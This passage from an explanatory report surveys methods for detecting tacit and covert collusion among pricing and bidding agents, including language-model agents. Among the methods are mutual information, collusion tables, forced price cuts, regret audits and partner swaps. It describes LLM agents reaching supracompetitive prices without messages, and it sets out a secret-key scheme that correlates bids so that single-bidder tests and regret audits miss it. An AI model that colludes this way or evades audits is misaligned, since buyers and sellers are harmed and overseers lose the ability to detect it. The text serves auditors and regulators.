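On days with a high forecast, each honest seller prices high with probability 0.887, and both do so with probability 0.787. Since 0.887 × 0.887 = 0.787, their prices are independent on those days. Their prices are also independent on days with a low forecast, so the mutual information conditional on the forecast is zero. If the sellers' prices agreed for some reason unrelated to the forecast, the conditional mutual information would still be 0.278 bits.

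Controlling for the wrong variable can create dependence where none existed. Suppose two sellers independently choose high or low prices at random, and an analyst looks only at rounds in which their average price was in the middle. One seller must have priced high and the other low in those rounds, so the analyst can infer either price from the other. The auction constants in Bajari and Ye's regression had a milder version of this effect, because the average bid in an auction depends on the individual bids. The analyst should control for what agents knew before they acted and leave out anything their actions produced.

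Mutual information also depends on variation. If two sellers always price high, p(high, high) and both individual shares are 1, so the mutual information is log₂ 1 = 0. The two grim-trigger sellers in the example game do this as long as neither undercuts, so an analyst who measured only dependence would classify their prices as independent, even though this is a textbook case of tacit collusion.

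### Estimating dependence from short records

With limited data, even independent agents appear to share information, because chance alone makes some pairs of actions more common than others. For N rounds and agents with a and b possible actions, the estimate is too high by about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With two actions per agent and 20 rounds, the bias is only 0.04 bits. With ten prices per seller and 200 rounds, it is about 0.29 bits, so two independent sellers would appear more dependent than the pair that agreed 80 per cent of the time.

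In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) dealt with this bias in short games between language-model agents by sorting each agent's guesses into two groups and adding half an observation to every cell before calculating mutual information. If two sellers agree in eight of ten rounds, with cell counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4, adding a half to each count lowers the estimate from 0.278 to 0.189 bits.

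A permutation test checks whether the remaining dependence could be due to chance. The analyst leaves A's record unchanged, shuffles the order of B's actions and recalculates the mutual information. Repeating this many times shows how high the estimate, including its bias, would be if the agents' actions were unrelated. Suppose A and B each price high in 10 of 20 rounds and agree in 16 of them. Only about 2.3 per cent of shuffles give a mutual information at least as high, which is fairly good evidence of dependence. With the same proportions over ten rounds, the figure is about 21 per cent.

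Simple shuffling produces false alarms when prices drift. If two unrelated sellers both raise their prices gradually over a year, their records will match far better in the original order than in a random one. Shifting one seller's whole record by a few weeks avoids part of this problem, because it misaligns the two records while preserving each seller's own pattern over time. Riedl used such shifts alongside ordinary shuffles and, as a further check, removed time trends first. For conditional mutual information, the analyst shuffles only among rounds with the same public signal.

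### Rock-paper-scissors and poker

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, proposed mutual information between players' actions as an indicator of collusion. They report that it detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended the method to poker. They define collusion as covert cooperation that disadvantages other players, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents that reach high prices without any agreement.

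Rock-paper-scissors is an unusually favourable setting for these measures because the actions of honest players who choose at random share no information, and there are no costs or demand to control for. Poker is more like a market, because honest players' actions depend on one another. One player's raise makes the others more likely to fold, and the cards on the table affect everyone's bets. An analyst therefore needs records of honest play to know how much dependence is normal.

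Mutual information does not show who benefits from the dependence. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, measured this directly. They used a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a game. Whenever a player acts, these estimates change, and the changes show how much the action helped or harmed each player. Adding them up over the game gives what they call a collusion table. In one of their examples, the actions of players A and B have these effects:

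| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 |
| B | +8 | −6 |
| C | −5 | −7 |

Each column sums to zero because every gain in poker is another player's loss. A and B each make choices that cost them money and help the other. Their total impact score adds up the effects they have on themselves and each other: −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. Their marginal impact score measures how much better each player treats its partner than it treats the third player: (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. The other two pairs have negative scores on both measures.

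To test the method, Mazrooei and colleagues trained software players to play a simplified three-player version of Texas Hold'em. They trained colluders to value a partner's winnings at 90 per cent of their own. The colluders sent no messages, but the shared reward built in their cooperation, so they did not discover tacit collusion for themselves. The test also included "accidental colluders", which always played as if the neighbour on one side were a partner, whoever sat there. An investigator must distinguish these clumsy players from real partners.

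Winnings alone would have been a poor way to identify the colluders. The strong colluders won about 36 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, compared with 32 for strong honest players. The weak colluders lost about 12, slightly less than the 15 that weak honest players lost, so a search for players with unusually high winnings would have missed them. *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012), a thesis on the same method, reports promising accuracy in detecting both strong and weak colluders. The scores rank pairs for human investigators and do not establish that any particular pair colluded.

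Applying the method to markets would take some care. A seller that raises its price nearly always helps its rivals, since some of its customers go to them, so an honest seller whose costs have risen would appear generous. The marginal score would also miss a cartel that included every seller, because each would treat all the others equally well while buyers paid higher prices. A tester would have to include buyers in the table and compare each price with the one that would have earned the seller the most.

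### Dependence from one round to the next

Agents that react to each other may appear independent within a round. Suppose A prices high or low at random each round and B always copies A's previous price. Their prices in the same round have zero mutual information, but A's price in one round determines B's price in the next, so the mutual information at a lag of one round is one bit. Price-matching like that seen at German petrol stations would produce this kind of dependence.

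Riedl applied lagged measures to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the group's size and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth, so they had to find complementary roles. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: with basic instructions, with an invented personality for each agent, and with a personality plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

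One measure was how much the guesses of three agents together revealed about the group's next error. After correction for bias and time trends, this was indistinguishable from zero in the first two conditions but clearly positive when agents were told to think about one another (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). That short instruction produced measurable coordination between agents that exchanged no messages, though groups in all three conditions solved the task about equally often. The agents were cooperating honestly on a shared task, so dependence can be measured in such groups but does not prove collusion.

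Riedl also looked for synergy, which is information that agents' actions contain only in combination. Suppose the next group error depends only on whether agents A and B made the same choice. Examining each agent separately would reveal nothing about the error, but the two choices together would predict it perfectly. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's experiment as an example of how to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts.

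The evidence for synergy was much stronger across all the groups than within any one of them. On one test, which compared the whole group's predictive power with that of its members, only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. Combining the p-values of all the groups nevertheless gave a result below 10⁻¹⁶. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether synergy exists somewhere among 600 groups, but the test would have been almost no help to an investigator who has to decide about one particular group.

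Tacit collusion also poses a more basic problem for measures of lagged dependence. Grim-trigger sellers respond to past prices, which everyone can see. If the analyst controls for these prices as public information, each seller's next price depends only on its own strategy, and the conditional mutual information is zero. If the analyst does not control for them, honest sellers that respond to each other's price cuts will show dependence too. Measures of dependence are therefore better suited to detecting coordination through something the auditor cannot observe, such as private messages or a secret key, than coordination through public prices.

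### Competitive bids that move together

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a form of collusion that appears only in the dependence between bidders. In the auctions it considers, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so bidders benefit from low bids. An auditor can predict part of each bid from public information, and the rest is the residual. Honest bidders' residuals are independent, but the colluders coordinate theirs while keeping each bidder's marginal distribution (the distribution of its bids taken alone) exactly as it would be under honest bidding.

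They can do this with a secret key. In each round, every colluder feeds the key and some public data, such as the round number, into the same pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. All of them obtain the same number z. Each then combines it with a private random number e:

√ρ z + √(1 − ρ) e.

If z and e are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the combination is also standard normal for any ρ between 0 and 1. Each bidder converts the result into a residual with its usual distribution. The residuals are independent when ρ = 0 and always rise and fall together when ρ = 1. This is covert collusion because the colluders share a key, even though they exchange no messages during the auctions.

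A simple example shows how the seller loses. Two bidders each submit bids spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Relationship between the bids | Average highest bid |
|---|---|
| Always equal | 1/2 |
| Independent | 2/3 |
| Opposite (one is 1 minus the other) | 3/4 |

When the bids are always equal, the highest bid is the same as either bidder's bid and averages 1/2. Independent bids would give the seller an average of 3/4, even though each bidder bids high equally often in both cases. Taking turns bidding high would hurt the colluders, because the seller needs only one high bid to get a good price.

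When the seller loses revenue, the colluders usually profit, but not always. Xu and colleagues simulated groups of two to five colluders facing up to six outsiders, and strong coupling raised the colluders' joint profit in every configuration they checked. But it lowered their profit in a special case where the outsider always bid 0.9. The colluders then won less often and still paid more than 0.9 when they won.

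No test of a single bidder's record can detect this scheme, because the record has the same distribution whether the bidder is honest or colluding. A test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent therefore has a power of exactly 5 per cent, however long the record. In simulations with up to 10,000 rounds, six statistics calculated from one bidder's residuals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55, while a test on pairs of bidders reached a power of 1 on the same data.

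The result depends on the colluders drawing a fresh z in every round. If z partly carries over between rounds, each bidder's residuals also become correlated from round to round. With a persistence of 0.5, the correlation between a bidder's successive residuals was 0.40, which a test of that bidder's record alone can detect.

### Two copies of one model

Bidders may not need a key. If two companies build their agents on the same language model, the agents may respond to the same public data in similar ways that an auditor cannot predict. Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 models from 19 developers, giving each model three different prompts to create 60 agents. The agents bid for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses its words. Each round presented an order with six features, such as size and urgency. The team removed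 the effect of these features from the bids with three regressions of increasing detail, then correlated the residuals. At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlations were:

| What the regression included | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| All six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| All six, with squares and interactions | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

The most detailed regression predicted bids in rounds that were not used to fit it, so overfitting cannot explain the remaining correlation, which averages +0.053 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). The correlation varies widely between developers, from −0.05 to +0.17.

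An auditor could not detect a correlation of 0.053 in a single pair of agents over 200 rounds. Independent agents would show correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 in 95 per cent of such records. The effect on prices would also be small. If two bids are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the higher one averages 0.564σ above the mean when they are independent and 0.549σ above it when their correlation is 0.053. Xu and colleagues accordingly treat the experiment as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of its size. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the size could be quite different for current ones.

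Higher temperatures weakened the dependence. In the most detailed regression, the average correlation between copies of the same model fell from 0.070 at a temperature of 0 to −0.004 at 1.4, and a permutation test of the trend gave p = 0.002. The estimates for individual temperatures are less convincing, because the confidence interval excluded zero only at a temperature of 0.3. Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require higher temperatures. Companies might resist this because it would also make bids more erratic.

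This coupling is hard to call collusion, because the agents have no strategy for rewarding or punishing one another and the companies may not know that they use the same model. The dependence also appears only in the part of each bid that the auditor can't predict. At a temperature of 0, a model's bid should be fixed by its prompt and the order it sees, so an auditor with a copy of the agent could predict the bid exactly and would find no residual.

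Bonjour and colleagues compared the actions of different agents, and Mazrooei and colleagues measured how each agent's actions affected the others. Before either study, Bajari and Ye tested for correlated residuals across pairs of firms, and Xu and colleagues call such correlations standard in screening for cartels. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that every empirical detection method they know of in research on algorithmic collusion compares one agent's prices or bids with a competitive benchmark. Their mathematical result is sound, but it covers only tests that use one bidder's record. They argue that regret audits also miss the scheme, for a different reason.

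An auditor who has every bidder's record can also estimate the harm by shuffling the order of each bidder's residuals independently and recalculating the average winning bid. In the two-bidder example, shuffling raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, and the difference is the seller's loss. With real bids, the estimate depends heavily on the regression. In the language-model experiment it varied by a factor of about ten, so Xu and colleagues reported only the correlations. An estimated loss also doesn't prove a conspiracy, because bidders with lawful reasons to move together were strongly correlated in the Ethereum auctions the team studied.

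## Forcing a price cut, and auditing for missed gains

Measures of dependence detect no dependence when sellers never change their prices. A tester who can rerun the agents can create the missing variation by making one of them cut its price. An auditor who has only the agents' logs can instead calculate how much profit each seller missed by not cutting its price. Both methods target tacit collusion, and most of the evidence comes from agents that exchanged no messages. The exception is a covert scheme in which bidders share a secret key.

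### Making one agent undercut

A forced deviation starts once the agents' prices have stopped changing systematically. The tester saves the agents' state and runs two copies of the market from there. In one copy, the tester sets a low price for A for one round, then lets A choose its own prices again. The other copy runs undisturbed. If both copies have the same demand and random numbers, the cut caused any later difference between them. Language models add randomness of their own, so the tester has to repeat both runs many times and compare averages.

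Suppose that A and B, the sellers in the two-seller game, follow a more forgiving rule than the grim trigger. After any undercut both price low for two rounds, then both return to the high price. A forced cut in round 1 produces this record:

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | A's profit if undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Low (forced) | High | 15 | 10 |
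| 2 | Low | Low | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Low | Low | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | High | High | 10 | 10 |

A gains 5 in the round of the cut and loses 5 in each of the next two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cut changes A's discounted profits by 5 − 4.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, so A would not have chosen it. If the punishment lasted only one round, the change would be 5 − 4.5 = +0.5, and the threat would be too weak to deter A. If B ignored the cut, A would keep the extra 5.

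Retaliation alone is weak evidence of collusion in this game, because a low price always earns B more in the current round. Current profit cannot explain the return to the high price in round 4, but a tester who requires such a return would miss grim-trigger sellers, who never go back to the high price after a cut.

In many markets, a competitive seller also lowers its price when a rival does, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. The tester should therefore work out B's most profitable price for each price A charges. B's response looks like punishment if B charges less than that, or continues to do so after A restores its price.

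### Learning to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues applied this test to algorithmic pricing in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices at the same time, each aiming only to maximize its own profit. All the agents had the same settings and experimented less as training went on, so the results describe their pricing after they had finished learning. The agents settled on supracompetitive prices without communicating. When a rival undercut them, they responded with punishments that faded over several rounds, much like the forgiving rule above.

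Q-learning is poorly suited to real companies because it needs long, costly training and competitors can exploit it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked whether agents without these drawbacks would also set high prices. They put language models in the same kind of market. After each round, each agent saw every price and the demand for its own product, but the researchers did not tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer. They instructed it to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation.

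Pairs of these agents quickly reached supracompetitive prices. Fish and her co-authors compared two prompts that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to supracompetitive prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist controlling both firms would earn. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, for agents built on different algorithms and for first-price auctions.

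Fish and colleagues regressed each agent's price on its competitor's earlier prices. After a competitor priced low, the agent tended to price low for several rounds, with the response fading over time, and high prices likewise tended to follow high prices. The response was steeper under the prompt that produced the higher prices. This pattern is consistent with reward and punishment, but the agents chose the price changes used in the regression. A forced deviation is better evidence because the tester knows what caused the cut.

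They also ran an intervention they call implantation, in which they reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage from another session that warned against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the passage. Implanting reasoning about undercutting lowered prices. This is stronger evidence than looking for signs of collusion in the agent's reasoning, because it shows that the content of the text affects the price. It establishes that reasoning about the risk of a price war helps keep prices up. The regression provides the evidence on whether the competitor would really have started one.

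### Four generators on a power grid

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, applied a forced deviation to a market where high prices have an obvious explanation other than collusion. Power lines have limited capacity, so a generator may be able to charge high prices simply because no rival can deliver enough electricity to its area. The simulated market had four generators on a network of seven locations. Each agent chose how steeply its asking price rose with its output. It then learned its own output, its own profit, and the price at every location, but not the others' bids.

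They trained agents in 18 versions of the market, combining three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and a grid with or without binding limits. Each version ran for 100,000 rounds, during which they gradually removed random experimentation. To choose versions for the behavioural tests, they first calculated how far prices and profits exceeded the competitive benchmark, how much prices varied, how closely the agents' bids moved together, and how much each agent could gain from a one-off deviation. They kept only the versions in which bidding was stable, the agents were not all bidding at the limit of their permitted range, and at least one agent had a worthwhile deviation. Three versions met these criteria, all with binding grid limits.

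Their tests used three criteria:

| Criterion | What they did | What would suggest collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Replaced one agent's strategy with the most profitable bid for the current round | Rivals bid lower for a while, hurting the deviator, then return |
| Shortsight | Retrained the agents with little memory and almost no concern for later profit | Bids become more competitive |
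| Best responses | Let each agent in turn switch to its most profitable bid, repeatedly | The first deviators gain, then end up worse off than before |

In both versions with low demand, rivals lowered their bids after the deviation and later raised them back towards their old levels. In one of these versions, two rivals reacted strongly while the third barely changed its bids. In the version with medium demand, nobody retaliated and the deviator kept its gain. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou classified the two low-demand versions as consistent with collusion. They attributed the high prices in the medium-demand version to structural market power, meaning the advantage that the grid gave the generators.

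In the shortsight test, the criterion predicted that bids would fall when the agents had no memory and gave no weight to the future, but they did not consistently do so. The researchers repeated the forced deviation on these agents, found that the punishment had gone, and counted this as evidence of collusion. This is weak support, since an agent without a record of past rounds can hardly respond to a past deviation. The persistence of high bids is more informative because it suggests, as the researchers accept, that the grid supported much of the price even in the two markets where the agents had learned to punish.

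Two out of three does not estimate how often such agents collude, because the researchers chose the most suspicious markets and left 15 untested. They also chose markets where a deviation would be profitable, which is half of what the best-response criterion tests for. The criteria are qualitative, with no numerical threshold or false-positive rate, and the punishment criterion does not distinguish retaliation from an ordinary competitive response. The agents acted separately once trained, but during training the part of each agent that evaluated its bids could also use joint information about the market, which rival companies would not normally share.

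### What a response proves, and what silence permits

Critics of the Q-learning experiments doubt that the agents learned to collude. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the algorithm Calvano's team used and found that the simulations were not enough to show that such algorithms systematically learn collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could produce outcomes that look collusive.

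The accidental lock-in described by Chica and colleagues shows how poor exploration could even imitate punishment. If neither agent undercut the other during training, the row of B's table for a round in which A priced low and B priced high still contains only zeros. When the tester forces A to price low, B uses this row, where the prices are tied. If the program breaks ties in favour of the low price, B appears to retaliate, although it has learned nothing about undercutting. The tester can check for this by counting how often training reached that row, or by training new agents with different starting values.

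Carissimo and colleagues also object, but they accept that the agents' prices are collusive and blame the designers for choosing settings that independent companies would not. The disagreement is partly about whether experimentation costs anything. Carissimo's team counted the profits that the agents earned while learning, so a long period of random pricing was expensive. A company that trains its agent in a simulator avoids that cost, although the agent may then meet rivals unlike the ones it trained with. The team's million combinations also all used constant rates of experimentation, so they did not directly compare a constant rate with one that falls over time.

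High prices can also arise without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* gives an example in which one of two sellers uses an algorithm with almost no calibrated regret, yet the other can steer it into supracompetitive prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated a simpler case. Their two Q-learning agents kept one estimate per price and no record of earlier rounds, so neither could recognise an undercut. In most of 100 runs, they still settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. A single forced price cut would change the rival's estimates only slightly and might produce no visible response.

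If B does not respond to a forced cut, the tester can conclude only that retaliation against that cut is not keeping the price up. This counts against collusion in Harrington's narrow sense, which requires punishment, but it does not show that the price is competitive or that buyers are unharmed. B might still punish a deeper or longer cut, or respond only after the tester has stopped recording.

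A response to a forced price cut is also limited evidence, because it shows that a threat of punishment exists but not that high prices depend on it. The electricity agents kept bidding high after they had lost the ability to punish. To find out whether the threat is necessary, the tester has to remove it, for example by replacing the rival, and see whether the price falls.

### Calibrated regret

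A regret audit avoids the question of why prices are high. The auditor takes a seller's record and looks for a rule of the form "whenever you charged this price, charge that one instead" that would have earned more. Calibrated regret is the average gain per round from the best such rule:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(pₜ), qₜ) − u(pₜ, qₜ)].

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the seller's price in round t, qₜ is its rivals' prices in that round, and u is the seller's profit. The rule σ assigns each price the seller used a replacement, which may be the same price.

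If A and B both price high in every round, the best rule for A replaces high with low. A would have earned 15 instead of 10, so its regret is 5 per round. If both always price low, replacing low with high would have reduced A's profit from 5 to 2, so the best rule leaves the price unchanged and the regret is 0.

The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a grim-trigger seller has a regret of 5 even though undercutting would have started a price war and lost it money in the long run. This is deliberate, because *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* classifies equilibria that rely on punishing deviations as collusive and regards algorithms that learn to account for rivals' reactions as problematic. The regret is 5 whether the sellers are threatening each other, following a secret agreement or stuck at the high price by accident. The audit therefore covers cases that a forced deviation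 misses, but it cannot tell which of the three is happening.

A simpler measure, called external or best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. It can miss collusion when a seller has private information. In an example from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, seller 1 can recognise buyers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, because it could no longer charge the low-value buyers a different price. But seller 1 would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

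The simpler measure can fail even without private information. Hartline and colleagues prove that in some markets one seller can steer another into supracompetitive prices while both have vanishing external regret. The steered seller in their proof uses a common type of learning algorithm that favours whichever prices would have earned most so far. Both sellers earn more than they would in any equilibrium.

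If every seller has a calibrated regret of zero, their joint behaviour is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no seller could gain by changing its price, even knowing how that price correlates with its rivals' prices. Sellers can therefore all charge more on busy days without failing the audit. In the two-seller game, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to price low, since a low price earns more whatever the rival does.

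The guarantee holds only if every seller has low regret. In the example from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the seller that was steered into high prices would pass the audit, but Hartline and colleagues argue that the seller that steered it would fail. An auditor who checks only one seller could miss the problem.

### Profits at prices nobody charged

To calculate regret, the auditor needs to know what a seller would have sold at other prices, but sales records show only what it sold at the price it chose. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* solves this with randomisation. Many learning algorithms already choose prices at random, with higher probabilities for those they estimate will do well. If the seller records these probabilities, the auditor can use each round as a small experiment to estimate sales at other prices.

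Suppose A prices high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2, and B always prices high. In 100 rounds, A prices low about 20 times and earns 15 each time. To estimate what A would earn per round by always pricing low, the auditor divides each of these profits by 0.2, which gives 75, counts the other rounds as zero, and averages over all 100 rounds to get 20 × 75/100 = 15. A earns 10 in each of the 80 or so rounds when it prices high. Dividing by 0.8 gives 12.5, so the estimate for the high price is 80 × 12.5/100 = 10. Pricing low instead of high would have earned A 5 more in 80 per cent of rounds, so its regret is 4 per round. The actual audit uses this method to estimate sales, then calculates profit from an assumed cost.

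When the probabilities are constant, a simple average of the rounds in which A priced low works just as well, but it can be biased when the probabilities change. If A prices low mostly on quiet days, for example, the simple average understates what the low price earns on busy days. Dividing by the probability corrects this by giving more weight to the few busy days on which A priced low.

For each round, the auditor needs the price charged, the quantity sold, and the probability of each price the seller might have charged. The audit doesn't require the source code or the rivals' prices, so a seller can prove its own conduct without rivals' help. Cryptography can establish that the seller drew its price from the stated probabilities.

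These probabilities are hard to obtain for an agent built on a language model, which may reason at length before naming a price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* describes a procedure that should work for these agents too. In a small share of rounds, a separate program replaces the agent's price with one drawn at random from the full list. The probability of each final price is then known exactly, given the price the agent proposed. To give each of k possible prices a probability of at least π, the program draws at random in a share kπ of the rounds. If the highest price is 1, this increases regret by at most kπ.

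Rare prices make the estimate noisy, because a price with a probability of 0.001 counts a thousand times over whenever it occurs. The auditor therefore adds an error margin to the estimated regret and passes the seller only if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the auditor is prepared to tolerate. To pass a seller with a regret below r and fail one with a regret above 2r, each with probability at least 1 − α, it is enough to have

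T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where p̄ is the highest price.

With ten prices of up to 1, a tolerated regret of 0.05, 95 per cent confidence and random prices in 5 per cent of rounds, so that π is 0.005, the formula requires about 27 billion rounds. This figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, and a sharper analysis might reduce it a great deal. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the large data requirement and see the audit as better suited to online markets with very many transactions. A petrol station that changes its price ten times a day could not supply enough data.

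### The 2025 refinement

The original audit works only if the seller gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round. A seller may have ordinary reasons to exclude some prices. It might always charge 2.99 and never 3.00, or know something about its customers that rules out certain prices.

Hartline and colleagues therefore allow gaps in the record and fill them with the assumption least favourable to the seller. Demand cannot rise when a seller raises its own price, so sales at an unused price can be no higher than sales at the next lower price the seller did use, and the auditor assumes they are equal. If a shop sells to 40 per cent of visitors at 2.99 and never charges 3.00, the auditor assumes 40 per cent would also have bought at 3.00. The resulting regret of one cent per sale hardly matters. If the seller has never used a lower price, the auditor assumes every visitor would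 have bought.

Sellers that never undercut each other cannot pass by leaving the low price out of their records, because the auditor would assume the low price sells to everybody. An honest seller that never varies its price may also fail, because the auditor would assume it could have charged more without losing a customer. Failing the audit therefore means the seller has not demonstrated competitive pricing, which is much weaker than evidence of collusion. Hartline and colleagues defend putting the burden on sellers by pointing out that good learning algorithms are easy to obtain and can pass.

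They also offer a way to audit sellers who did not record their probabilities. If an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, the share of rounds in which it charged each price during a short period is a good estimate of the probability of that price. They leave open the problem of testing whether the algorithm changes slowly, which an auditor would still have to verify.

### Unknown costs

Whether a price was the best reply depends on the seller's costs, which the auditor usually knows only roughly. The audit gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by calculating the regret for every cost in a plausible range and using the lowest result. It also assumes that the cost stays the same throughout the record. If an honest seller's supplier changes prices every week, the audit could find regret where there is none.

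If an auditor knows only that a seller's cost lies within a wide range, collusive pricing can go undetected, as the simulation of Q-learning agents without memory shows. Seller 1 had a cost of 0.1 and usually charged 0.60 while its rival charged 0.65. Given the demand in that market, seller 1 would sell to 34 per cent of buyers at 0.60 and 44 per cent at 0.50. At its true cost, the lower price would earn more per buyer, 0.176 instead of 0.169. If its cost were 0.3, the lower price would earn less, 0.088 instead of 0.102, so 0.60 could be an honest price at that cost even though it is collusive at 0.1.

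The audit estimated seller 1's regret at about 0.012 for its true cost and about 0.003 for a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew the true cost and pass if a cost of 0.3 were plausible. The algorithm had found prices that looked competitive for a more expensive product without being given a false cost.

This comparison used the estimates without an error margin. The published formula gives a margin of about 150 at 95 per cent confidence, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95, so even a million rounds were far too few for the formal test. The point about costs still holds, because regret calculated from the true demand showed a similar pattern. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating a seller's costs to narrow the range. Companies that supply pricing software could also be required to log the costs their customers enter.

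### Bidders who pass with a shared key

Xu and colleagues argue that regret audits would also miss their coupled bidders, which use a secret key to make the unexplained parts of their bids rise and fall together. They offer a proof and a simulation, which support different conclusions.

The proof shows that the coupled bidders do have regret. In their model, the item is worth v to a bidder, with v spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the competitive bid against one rival is v/2. Under perfect coupling, both bidders add the same random amount s, so each bids v/2 + s. A bidder who knows s and bids c beats its rival with probability 2(c − s) and expects to earn

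(v − c) × 2(c − s).

This is highest at c = v/2 + s/2, so each bidder would do better by following the shared signal only halfway. If both kept adjusting to each other, the weight they put on the signal would fall to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, until they were bidding competitively again. The scheme is not an equilibrium, and an auditor with perfect data and a threshold of zero would catch it.

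The simulation compares this regret with that of honest bidders. Xu and colleagues assume that honest bids contain the same amount of unexplained variation, but that it is independent between bidders and does not increase their profits. Honest bidders therefore also have regret, which was 0.0084 when the variation had a standard deviation of 0.10. Strong coupling (ρ = 0.9) reduced regret by 0.0060, to about 0.0024. An auditor who set the threshold high enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the colluders, and would rank the colluders as more competitive.

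Coupling lowered regret in every configuration tested, with different numbers of bidders, amounts of variation and distributions of value. The best replacement rule was chosen on one half of the data and its gain measured on the other half, because choosing and scoring a rule on the same rounds exaggerates regret. But the general claim that coupled bidders never have more regret than honest ones is only a conjecture.

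The conclusion also depends on the variation in honest bids being noise. Some of it may reflect what bidders privately know about the item. Bidding differently from the auditor's prediction could then be the right choice and cause little regret, and an auditor might be able to set a threshold below 0.0024 without failing honest bidders. Collecting enough data for a threshold that low would be difficult, because the number of rounds in the formula grows with the inverse square of the tolerated regret.

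## Swapping partners and identities

A partner swap tests whether a high price depends on a particular rival, whereas a forced price cut shows only how a rival responds. The test replaces agent A's rival, B, with a newcomer. If A and B keep prices high because of something only they share, such as a history or a secret code, A should treat the newcomer differently from B.

### Comparing four pairs

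Suppose A and B price high in 90 per cent of rounds, and the share falls to 15 per cent when C replaces B. This doesn't yet show that A and B were coordinating, because C may price low whoever it faces. To measure C's own style, the tester also pairs B and C with D, an agent that has no connection to any of the others. If Y is the share of high prices, averaged over the two sellers in a pair, the results might be:

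| | Paired with B | Paired with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 |

When D is the partner, replacing B with C lowers the share by only 0.10. The newcomer's style therefore explains about 0.10 of the fall of 0.75 that occurred with A, and the rest is specific to A and B:

Y(A,B) − Y(A,C) − Y(D,B) + Y(D,C) = 0.90 − 0.15 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.65.

If every seller had a fixed style and ignored its partner, the sum would add each style's contribution once and subtract it once, so the estimate would be zero.

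This cancellation works only if the outcome is the sum of the two sellers' styles. It fails if the tester counts the rounds in which both sellers price high. Suppose A and B each price high at random in 95 per cent of rounds, C and D each do so in 30 per cent, and no seller reacts to another. A and B both price high in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of rounds. The share is 28.5 per cent for A with C and for D with B, and 9 per cent for D with C. The estimate is then 0.42, even though no sellers are coordinating.

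The estimate is also less precise than each of the four shares used to calculate it. If each share has a standard error of 0.03, the estimate has a standard error of 0.06. The tester has to calculate these errors from repeated runs, because the rounds within one run depend on each other.

The result depends heavily on which newcomers the tester picks. If all four sellers follow the grim trigger, every pair keeps its prices high and the estimate is zero, although every pair is colluding. If C and D always price low, A and B give up the high price after one round with either of them, and the estimate is close to 1. A careful tester would try both kinds of newcomer, using those that always compete to check whether A and B price high only with a partner that does the same, and those that share A and B's strategy to check whether the two need each other in particular.

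### What has to stay the same

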